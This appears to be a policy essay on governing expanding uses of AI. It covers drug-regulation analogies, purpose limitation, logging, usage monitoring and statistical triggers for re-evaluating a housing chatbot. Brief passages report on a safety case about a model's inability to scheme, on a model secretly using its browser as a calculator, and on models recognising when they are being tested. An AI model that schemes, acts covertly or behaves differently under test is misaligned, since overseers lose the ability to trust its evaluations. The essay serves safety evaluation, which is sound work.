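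No company has to test a chatbot on lonely people before they start confiding in it, and once millions do, a bad result would be embarrassing. Drug companies get six more months of protection from generic competitors if they study their drugs in children. AI governance could borrow two features of this scheme. The regulator chooses the study, and the company gets the reward whatever the result. The reward itself wouldn't transfer, because AI companies don't face generic competitors waiting for a patent to expire.

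The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends mandatory industry fees to help fund regulators that hire outside evaluators, and it wants developers to give those evaluators access to their models. A regulator could then commission a six-month trial of chatbots for isolated adults without waiting for a company to volunteer.

However, fees can give an industry influence over its regulator. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates with the industry every five years over how to use the money, and reports to the companies on its spending and deadlines. A legislature could avoid some of this influence by fixing the fee in law, for instance as a share of revenue.

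Paying for finished studies would also be better than accepting promises of them. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

### Harm reports that record the use

To be useful to an investigator, a report that a chatbot gave a wrong dose would also need to include the model version, the request, the user's role, whether the chatbot could act or only answer, and whether anyone caught the mistake. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, which offers advice to patients and clinicians, includes a standard form for incidents and near misses and a log for recording prompts and versions. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require developers and the companies that build on their models to disclose incidents, and suggests extending this to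 professionals such as doctors and teachers. It also suggests an AI ombudsman to take complaints from the public.

AI governance could do better than medicine at interpreting error reports, because a provider can estimate how often people use its product for a given purpose. When a drug is used off-label, the FDA often can't compare the number of reports with the number of uses. Suppose pharmacists report 40 wrong answers about children's doses in a month. If the provider counts 20,000 such questions that month, at least 1 in 500 answers was wrong. If it counts 4 million, the reported rate is 1 in 100,000, although the true rate could be much higher because most people don't file reports.

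People may also keep quiet to protect themselves. A nurse who used a personal account against hospital rules couldn't report the error without admitting to breaking them. Hospitals could accept anonymous reports, or promise not to punish staff who report a near miss promptly. Anonymity makes it harder to ask follow-up questions, but an incomplete report is still more useful than none.

### Reserving some uses for professionals

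Carpenter and Ezell note that AI's counterparts to licensed prescribers are still at an early stage. A provider could introduce a similar safeguard on a small scale by checking users' licences, so that only registered pharmacists could open a dose calculator.

This would do little if a general chatbot answered the same question for anyone, and the results of Weissman and colleagues suggest that instructions alone may not stop a chatbot from doing so. A stricter filter would also cut off people who have no doctor to ask. It makes more sense to restrict who can have the system take actions than who can get information from it. For example, the system could explain a dose to anyone but change a prescription only at a pharmacist's request.

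Professionals also make mistakes with AI, and it isn't settled who is liable for them. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* reports that doctors who receive unusual recommendations from AI may face greater legal liability than doctors who receive none, and that the question needs much more study. Liability gives doctors a reason to check the AI's advice, but it may also lead them to ignore an unusual recommendation that is right.

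### Purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose the most ambitious borrowing from surveillance law. They want to extend purpose limitation from personal data to the models trained on it. Under their rule, people could train, use or pass on a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's main example is the model that hospital researchers trained to detect depression from patients' voices. In the previous section an insurer reused it, but they also ask what happens if a company that evaluates job interviews obtains it. That company could acquire the model itself, or acquire the recordings and train its own.

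| Step | Under the GDPR | Under purpose limitation for models |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital trains the model | Covers the patients' data | Allowed, for psychiatric care |
| The hospital sells the model | Doesn't apply if the model contains no personal data | Forbidden for hiring |
| The hospital shares anonymised recordings, and the company trains its own model | Doesn't apply to anonymous data | Forbidden for hiring; the company has to find out why the hospital collected the recordings |
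| The company analyses an applicant's voice | Applies, but applicants may feel they have to consent | Forbidden |

The gap is in the middle two rows. The GDPR protects the patients while the data can identify them, and the applicants once the company analyses their voices, but it doesn't control how the model gets from one group to the other. The company might also build the model into a larger one that gives each applicant a single "resilience" score. The company would then never store or display a prediction of depression, and a rejected applicant would have trouble discovering that such a prediction had contributed to the decision.

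The EU's AI Act closes some of this gap. The interview software would count as high-risk from December 2027, and the ban on emotion recognition at work might already cover it, although depression is an illness rather than a passing emotion. But as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out, the Act doesn't require a high-risk system's purpose to be compatible with the reason people gave their data.

The model would probably also work worse in hiring. Suppose it detects 80 percent of people with depression and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. In a clinic where half of 1,000 patients have depression, it flags 450 people, 400 of whom have depression. Among 1,000 job applicants, of whom 50 have depression, it flags 135 people, only 40 of whom have depression. A better model would reduce these errors but make it easier to turn away people who are ill. Purpose limitation would forbid using either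 model in hiring.

To enforce the rule, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose duties that grow with the risk:

1. Anyone training a model checks that the data's original purpose fits the new one.
2. They assess what else people could do with the model, including uses they don't intend.
3. If those uses include high-risk ones such as hiring, they register the model in a public database.
4. If they want to release a registered model for download, they wait for a regulator's decision. The regulator could instead require hosted access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and controls who uses it.

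The proposal is hardest to apply to general-purpose models. Mozilla (2022) noted that a large part of the AI industry supplies systems without a specific intended purpose, including fairly ordinary ones such as object detectors. Today's chatbots were trained on web pages that people wrote for other purposes, so a strict reading of the rule could make nearly every chatbot unlawful. The rule fits much better where people gave sensitive data for a stated reason, as the psychiatric patients did. Even if it applied only to models trained on such data, it would cover the clearest breaches of trust.

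Lawmakers would also have to decide how strict to make the rule. The hospital might want to lend its model to a suicide prevention line, which few patients would mind. A law that allowed only the original purpose would require the hospital to ask them all again. If the law allowed any compatible purpose, someone would have to judge compatibility, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier complain that the GDPR leaves this to the organisations that want to reuse the data. Having a regulator decide for registered models would be slower but harder to abuse.

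Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that a strict rule could even help research, because patients who trust a hospital to keep its promise are more likely to volunteer. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of how many volunteers hospitals lose without such a rule.

### Restrictions built into the system

Software can enforce some limits by itself. A hospital could let a chatbot open only one patient's notes at a time, so that nobody could use it to rank all the patients on a ward. Fantin, Vogiatzoglou and colleagues have proposed building purpose limitation into police AI. In *Privacy Law Already Covers AI*, Captain Compliance urges companies to put purpose limits in the system and not just in a policy document, though it sells compliance products.

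How well this works depends on what the software has to recognise. *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (Lopez-Martinez, 2024) tests a filter that checks a chatbot's answers against drug labels. The filter picks out the drugs and diseases in an answer, looks up the approved uses in an FDA database, and asks a second model whether the answer recommends an unapproved use. Lopez-Martinez ran 14,300 questions about 35 drugs through Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and the filter flagged 15.4 percent of the answers.

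In a sample that people checked, about 86 percent of the flagged answers were off-label, and the filter caught about 80 percent of the off-label answers. If those rates held for all 14,300 questions, the filter would have wrongly flagged about 300 answers and missed about 460. It also didn't check for off-label doses or ages, so it would have missed a recommendation to give a child a drug approved only for adults.

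Even a perfect filter of this kind would block some good answers. One off-label use it flagged was prazosin, a blood pressure drug, for nightmares after trauma. A patient who has just been prescribed prazosin for nightmares needs an explanation, and the filter would refuse to give one. Before 2014, the same filter would have blocked advice to treat a baby's hemangioma with propranolol.

Limits on permissions are more dependable because they don't involve interpreting language. If a bank refuses any payment over €500 from a company's AI agent, no wording of the request will get a larger one through. The agent could still make ten payments of €500, so the company would need a daily limit as well.

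### Logs, expiry dates and public votes

Outsiders used logs of Flock searches to discover uses that the company hadn't advertised. A police force that uses a language model could keep a similar log and publish a summary, with the type of task, the suspected offence and the number of people involved. A request such as "Which of these people should we look at?" usually shows why the officer made it, which a number plate search doesn't. An independent auditor could read a random sample of requests and compare them with the reasons officers gave.

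Current proposals for AI records are less open than this. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register the most advanced models with governments, describing what each model does and how they monitor it after release. The registry would be confidential where necessary, partly to protect trade secrets. It would help regulators, but not a journalist trying to find out how the local police use AI.

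Expiry dates would also work for AI. The accounts manager who let an agent send payments on its own could make that permission expire after 90 days, and a city could approve a police trial for two years. McKernon and colleagues propose a milder version, in which developers confirm or update their registry entries twice a year. Renewal can become a formality, as it did for much of the PATRIOT Act, but this is less likely if the people requesting it have to hand over the logs and harm reports from the previous period.

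Requiring a public vote on new government uses of AI would provide the debate that Koops says is missing from function creep. Oakland, California, adopted such a rule for surveillance technology in 2018. City departments need the city council's approval to use the technology for any purpose the council hasn't already approved, even if they own the equipment.

A council can't vote on every prompt, but it could vote on categories of use, such as allowing officers to summarize incident reports with AI but not to select people to investigate. Officers could still gradually move into uses the council hadn't approved, so it would need logs to check what they do. A majority may also approve a use that mainly burdens a minority, and the people affected would then still need to go to court, as the two Britons who challenged the DNA database did.

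### What the tools cost

All these tools would block or delay some useful applications, most when a rule forbids a use outright and least when it only requires someone to disclose what they know. That is a reason to start with rules on claims, labels and reports where users mainly risk harming themselves, and to reserve prohibitions for uses that people can't refuse.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy. To count how many people ask a chatbot about suicide, a provider has to classify their conversations. Advertisers or the police could later want those records, so a safety measure could itself lead to function creep. Providers could reduce this risk by keeping counts instead of conversations, deleting the text after a fixed period, and accepting a legal ban on using safety records for anything else. But they can't investigate a harmful answer after deleting it, so the period can't be very short.

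Compliance is easier for large companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that high costs could reduce the number of developers and benefit existing large ones, and suggests lighter requirements for small companies with fewer users. But a company with few users can still affect many people. A ten-person company might sell interview software to only 20 employers who screen 100,000 applicants a year. For hiring tools, it would be better to count applicants than employers.

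Downloadable models are the hardest to control, because a developer can't take back files it has released. Hosted access would avoid this problem, but it would also stop researchers from examining a model on their own computers and let the developer decide who may use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that sites such as Hugging Face remove models that prove harmful. This would prevent new downloads but wouldn't remove existing copies.

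Rules on organisations that use models work better here. Regulators can find an employer or police force, its staff may report it, and it has something to lose by breaking the rules, whether it downloaded its model or rents one. McKernon and colleagues propose requiring anyone who uses a frontier model to check that its developer has registered it.

### Matching the tools to the uses

| How the use expands | Tools that suit it | Tools that do little |
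|---|---|---|
| People bring new personal problems to a chatbot | Limits on claims, harm reports, publicly commissioned tests | Public votes, purpose limitation |
| Professionals use a general tool for clients or patients | Labels, graded lists, harm reports | Limits on claims, if the seller never mentions the profession |
| A product reaches more vulnerable users | Tests with those users, and labels that name the groups tested | Professional licences, since these users mostly have no professional involved |
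| An agent gets wider permissions | Built-in limits, expiry dates, logs | Labels, once nobody checks each action |
| An organisation starts judging people with a model | Purpose limitation, open logs, and public votes if it is a state body | Evidence lists alone, because accuracy doesn't settle whether the use is fair |

Some uses need tools from both fields. If the police want a model to choose whom to investigate, neither a council vote nor a trial of the model is enough alone. The police should get approval for a limited trial and publish the results before the council votes on regular use. During the trial, officers could record the model's choices without acting on them, so that nobody would be questioned because of its mistakes.

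Hardly any of the tools would help someone who downloads a model and confides in it at home. There may be no seller making claims, no professional to consult and no log of the conversations, and most people wouldn't want the state to create such a log. Publicly commissioned tests could still help, because anyone can read the results before choosing a model.

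## When should a new use trigger a new evaluation?

Publicly commissioned tests help only if somebody decides which uses to test and when. A re-evaluation trigger lets a company, customer or regulator make part of that decision in advance. They set a condition, such as a certain number of users, and agree that a new evaluation must follow once it is met.

Suppose a company sells housing associations a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about repairs, bills and building rules. Before release, the company tests it on 3,000 realistic questions about those subjects and finds no serious errors. About 50,000 tenants then use it each month, mostly for a single conversation. Some ask about things the company didn't test, such as what to do about an eviction notice.

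### What 3,000 clean tests leave unknown

Kaur's formula for clean test answers has a shortcut called the rule of three. If something never happens in n independent cases, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. For the chatbot, 3,000 clean answers put the rate of serious errors below about 0.1 percent, with the same confidence.

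The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, but each subgroup has fewer cases. If only 300 of the questions came from tenants over 75, the limit for those tenants is 1 percent.

The limit of 0.1 percent applies only to questions like those in the test. Suppose a share s of real conversations is about something else. The test provides no evidence about those conversations, so in the worst case the chatbot gets all of them wrong. The limit for all conversations together is then:

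(1 − s) × 0.1% + s

If s is 8 percent, the limit is about 8.1 percent. The true rate is almost certainly much lower, but the test can't show that.

More tests of the same kind would barely help. Another 27,000 clean answers about repairs, bills and building rules would only lower the limit from 8.09 to 8.01 percent. But if the company picked 300 of the untested conversations at random and found no serious errors, the limit for that group would fall to 1 percent, and the overall limit to about 0.17 percent. (Each of the two limits has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined figure is at least 90 percent, not 95.)

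A test that covers the right uses can still miss rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. They ask a model each question many times, estimate how often it produces a harmful answer, and extrapolate from the worst questions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source, so it could help the housing company forecast rare errors about boilers but not errors about eviction.

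### Finding a use that nobody listed

The company can test only the uses it knows about. If a use makes up a share s of conversations and the company reads k of them at random, its chance of seeing the use at least once is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. For a use that makes up 0.1 percent of conversations, or about 50 tenants a month, reading 1,000 conversations gives a 63 percent chance and reading about 3,000 gives a 95 percent chance. Those 3,000 conversations would contain only about three examples on average, and a tired reader might file them under "other".

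A provider with millions of users needs software to do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced Anthropic's tool for this, now called Anthropic Insights. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, leaving out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or users.
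3. A second model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster.
4. A third model checks the descriptions for private information.

Clusters can reveal a use that nobody had listed as a category, but discarding small clusters hides uses that are still rare. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, that is 0.02 percent. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, a use with that share would account for about 500,000 messages a day. Hicke and Tomlinson applied a stricter minimum in their study of Bing Copilot, reporting only figures that covered more than 200 users.

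There are good reasons for these minimums. Annamalai and colleagues ran their own copy of the tool on invented medical conversations and showed that an attacker could recover a person's medical history from the summaries in up to 65 percent of cases. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) calls this kind of attack possible but extremely difficult in practice. Privacy testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks on Anthropic's published data and couldn't identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit assumed too weak an attacker.

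*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system that adds random noise to its counts to guarantee mathematically that adding or removing any one conversation has little effect on the results. The system also skips small clusters. Anthropic plans to raise its own minimums substantially, which will make new uses harder to spot unless it also takes larger samples. With a minimum of 50, a sample of a million conversations could reveal uses that make up about 0.005 percent of conversations.

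The wording of the question also affects the results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because its wording had probably produced misleading clusters. If researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, its output will include one each time, however small. Anthropic therefore recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

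### Why slow growth sets off no alarm

Suppose the housing company finds that 1 percent of tenants, or 500 a month, ask about eviction. It sets an alarm for any untested use that grows by more than 25 percent in a quarter. Questions about eviction then grow by 20 percent every quarter, while the total number of tenants stays the same.

| Quarters since the evaluation | Tenants a month asking about eviction | Growth since the previous quarter | Growth since the evaluation |
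|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | – | – |
| 1 | 600 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 720 | 20% | 44% |
| 4 | 1,037 | 20% | 107% |
| 8 | 2,150 | 20% | 330% |

A company can miss function creep if it compares each quarter's mix of uses only with the quarter before. Suppose a use grows by 20 percent each quarter and an alarm goes off at 25 percent growth. The alarm never goes off, although after two years the use is 4.3 times as large. The company should instead compare each quarter with the mix of uses at the time of the evaluation. The same alarm would then go off in the second quarter.

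Looking for unusual conversations wouldn't solve the problem, because each question about eviction may look ordinary. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested a similar case with language models that sort inputs into classes. When the researchers changed only how common each class was, every detector based on the model's confidence or the content of the inputs missed the change. A chi-squared test, which checks whether the class counts differ from the expected counts by more than chance would explain, caught it in 95 to 99 percent of cases.

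A chi-squared test can be too sensitive, though. With 250,000 conversations in each sample, it would flag a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, which may not matter. The company should decide how large a change matters and use the test only to rule out chance. A use that didn't exist when the evaluation was done has no earlier share to compare with, so the company has to count the people using it.

### A trigger based on harm as well as size

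The share of users who adopt a new use is a poor guide to whether it needs testing. If 5 percent of tenants started asking the chatbot for recipes, the worst likely result would be a spoiled meal. But if tenants asked whether they could sleep in a flat where the carbon monoxide alarm was sounding, one wrong answer could kill someone, even if only two tenants a month (0.004 percent of users) asked.

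Providers can measure the stakes of a use as well as its share of use overall. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford study from Anthropic's pilot, grouped 249,834 Claude conversations by how critical the task was. According to Anthropic, more than half involved consequential tasks, those that affect other people or are hard to undo. "Consequential" is therefore too broad to be a trigger by itself, because a provider would have to re-test more than half of what people do.

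Car makers decide how much evidence a safety feature needs based on how severe a failure could be, how often people are exposed to it, and how easily someone could control it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues applied the same factors to AI in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). For a chatbot that gives advice, it makes sense to replace control with how easily the harm can be undone, because the company usually can't intervene before the user acts on the answer.

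The housing company could set its trigger as the number of tenants a month who may bring an untested use before an evaluation has to start:

| Likely harm from a wrong answer | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a wasted phone call | No trigger | 10,000 |
| Serious, such as losing money or a home | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Grave, such as death or lasting injury | Hardly ever applies | 1 |

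These numbers are judgements, but arithmetic can inform them. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, a calculation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends for turning test results into forecasts. If one answer in 1,000 were seriously wrong and each user got one answer a month, 50 users would produce one such error every 20 months, and 1,000 users would produce one a month. The company doesn't know the failure rate before testing, so it has to guess the rate to set the threshold.

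Existing evidence can then move the threshold. If someone else has tested the same model on similar questions from similar people, the company might double the threshold. A test of an older version of the model would justify a smaller increase. If a complaint or an earlier test shows serious errors, the evaluation should start at once, whatever the count.

Most of the arguments will be about severity. A housing lawyer might rate losing a home as grave rather than serious, and the company would then have had to test eviction advice as soon as it found the first question. It would be better if housing advisers and tenants graded the uses, rather than the people who sell the chatbot.

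Software can help with the grading. *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) describes an IBM system that takes a description of a planned use, fills in a risk questionnaire, rates each risk as high, medium or low, and proposes tests. It can save effort by skipping irrelevant tests, such as a check for toxic language when a model only picks names out of documents. But a language model assigns the ratings. The process also starts only when somebody describes a use, so it won't find uses that users have invented.

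Planned changes don't need a count, because the company can test them before they start. If it wants the chatbot to file tenants' replies with a court, it should test that before the first filing. If a housing association asks for a list of tenants who have mentioned eviction, the request won't change any conversation or set off a usage alarm. Someone must decide whether the association may have the list at all, and testing the chatbot can't settle that.

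### Writing the trigger into a safety case

A company can write its triggers into its safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) noted that leading AI companies had yet to publish one. Google DeepMind has since published one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers don't want. The argument depends on tests of whether the model can act stealthily and whether it understands its own situation.

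Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed that case from outside the company, praised its clear structure but couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who run products such as Search and Android. This leaves unclear which new internal uses would fall outside the case. The case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but Barrett and colleagues found no measurable condition that would end it sooner. They recommend that every safety case state what would trigger re-evaluation and which model version, setting and level of ability it covers. Otherwise, they warn, a good case "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings change.

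Other papers agree that safety cases need upkeep. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a safety case as an ongoing process, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) asks developers to consider a system's risks throughout its life. But AI providers' commitments to this upkeep can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a promise to update safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and asks for more detail about what would make an update necessary.

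One way to avoid repeated re-evaluation would be to correct the model continuously. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) includes the claim that a system's error rate won't drift above a set limit during deployment, because developers keep training it on the situations that arise. The paper acknowledges that this fails where even a few errors can do great harm, since the training corrects an error only after it has happened. Continuous training might be enough for questions about parking permits, but it wouldn't help a tenant who had already missed a court deadline because of a wrong answer.

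Developers could also update the safety case itself automatically as new evidence arrives. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that such "dynamic" safety cases must handle large volumes of operational data and lack common standards and reliable automation. A short list of triggers is less ambitious but easier to implement. The housing company could list the three subjects it tested, the model version, the chatbot's permissions and the table of thresholds on one page.

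### Who starts the evaluation?

The provider of a hosted product can usually count its uses, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. The manager who would have to start the housing company's evaluation may have promised customers a new feature by spring. When OpenAI released its GPT-4o update, it gave good test scores more weight than a few testers' unease. A trigger is more useful if nobody has to argue for it, so the count could start the evaluation automatically. A manager who wanted to postpone it would have to give written reasons to someone outside the product team.

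Customers should also be able to trigger a new evaluation. A housing association may hear from its staff that three tenants missed a court date after using its chatbot, while the provider sees only three conversations that ended politely. When the provider can't see how people use its model, as with downloaded copies, the organisation that deploys it is often the only one that can count such cases.

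Independent reviewers are less likely to share the company's blind spots, but they are slow. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people three months, at about a day a week each. Anthropic began working with its three research partners in February 2026, used conversations from April and May, and published the first results in August. That work excluded data from business customers and didn't follow uses over a long period. Outside studies like these are better suited to checking the company's own counts once or twice a year than to giving early warning. Regulators could require outside reviewers for uses that might do grave harm, where the delay is easier to justify.

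### What happens to the use during testing?

An evaluation takes weeks or months, and people keep using the product in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call the wider version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to harm.

Developers often limit how many users a software change reaches at first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting a new version on 5 to 10 percent of traffic, watching errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and going back to the old version if results get worse. This works well for a change the company makes itself, but less well for a use that tenants have invented, because all 50,000 tenants already have access to it and there is no earlier version without it. Some harms also take longer than two days to appear. A tenant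 who gets the wrong deadline may be satisfied with the answer and learn of the mistake a month later in court.

Until the tests are finished, restricting some answers about eviction makes more sense than blocking every question, because some tenants have nobody else to ask and others would turn to a general chatbot that may be no better. The company's chatbot could keep explaining what an eviction notice is but stop stating deadlines, and pass anyone who mentions a court date to a human adviser. For questions about carbon monoxide, it should immediately stop answering in its own words and show fixed instructions to get out and call for help.

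The more severe and permanent the possible harm, the stricter the interim measure should be. The company also needs a deadline for finishing the evaluation. If it hasn't finished within 60 days, for example, the chatbot could stop giving eviction advice and provide only an adviser's phone number. Without a deadline, a mild restriction would let the company put off the evaluation indefinitely, much as drug companies have left many promised studies unfinished.

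### The re-test

In the second quarter after release, questions about eviction trigger the company's 25 percent alarm. Housing advisers grade the harm as serious and hard to undo, which sets the threshold at 1,000 tenants a month. The company prepares a test over the next two quarters, and in the fourth quarter the count reaches 1,037.

Real eviction questions would be more realistic than ones the company writes itself. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI builds tests from its traffic. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the old model's last reply and has a new model write another. Automated graders then check the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

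When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. On the kinds also covered by OpenAI's older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, it was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the older tests. Models also have more trouble recognising it as a test. A detector classified at least 98.9 percent of traditional test runs as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

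For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It also predicted that the model would secretly use its web browser as a calculator 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and only a small part to changes in what people asked. But they warn that their forecasts apply only to the kind of traffic they sampled, and that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

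Outsiders can try the same with WildChat, the public collection of conversations. Forecasts based on it were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. OpenAI notes that people may not have shared their more sensitive conversations, and that uses have changed since the conversations were collected in 2023 and 2024. WildChat is therefore least useful for finding new or sensitive uses.

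The housing company takes 300 recent eviction conversations, with tenants' permission and without their names, and asks housing advisers to check the chatbot's replies. General-purpose graders probably wouldn't be suitable, since they check for problems such as sexual content or deception and could easily miss a wrong deadline. The advisers find serious errors in 12 replies, or 4 percent. At that rate, about 41 of the 1,037 tenants each month would get seriously wrong advice.

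Most of the errors are wrong deadlines, so the company has the chatbot look deadlines up in a table that a lawyer keeps current. The company then has the corrected chatbot write new replies for 600 previously unused conversations and finds no serious errors. By the rule of three, the error rate is now below about 0.5 percent, or roughly five tenants a month. The company still has to decide whether that is acceptable, and it keeps passing people with court dates to an adviser.

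The company can now add eviction advice to the evaluated scope and use the current number of eviction questions as the new starting point for that use. It shouldn't reset the starting point for every use, because that would erase the record of how much the untested uses have grown. Untested uses make up 7 percent of conversations, so the worst-case limit for the whole chatbot is still about 7.1 percent. Most of these uses involve noisy neighbours and parking, where a wrong answer does little harm, and the company can leave each one untested until it reaches its own threshold.
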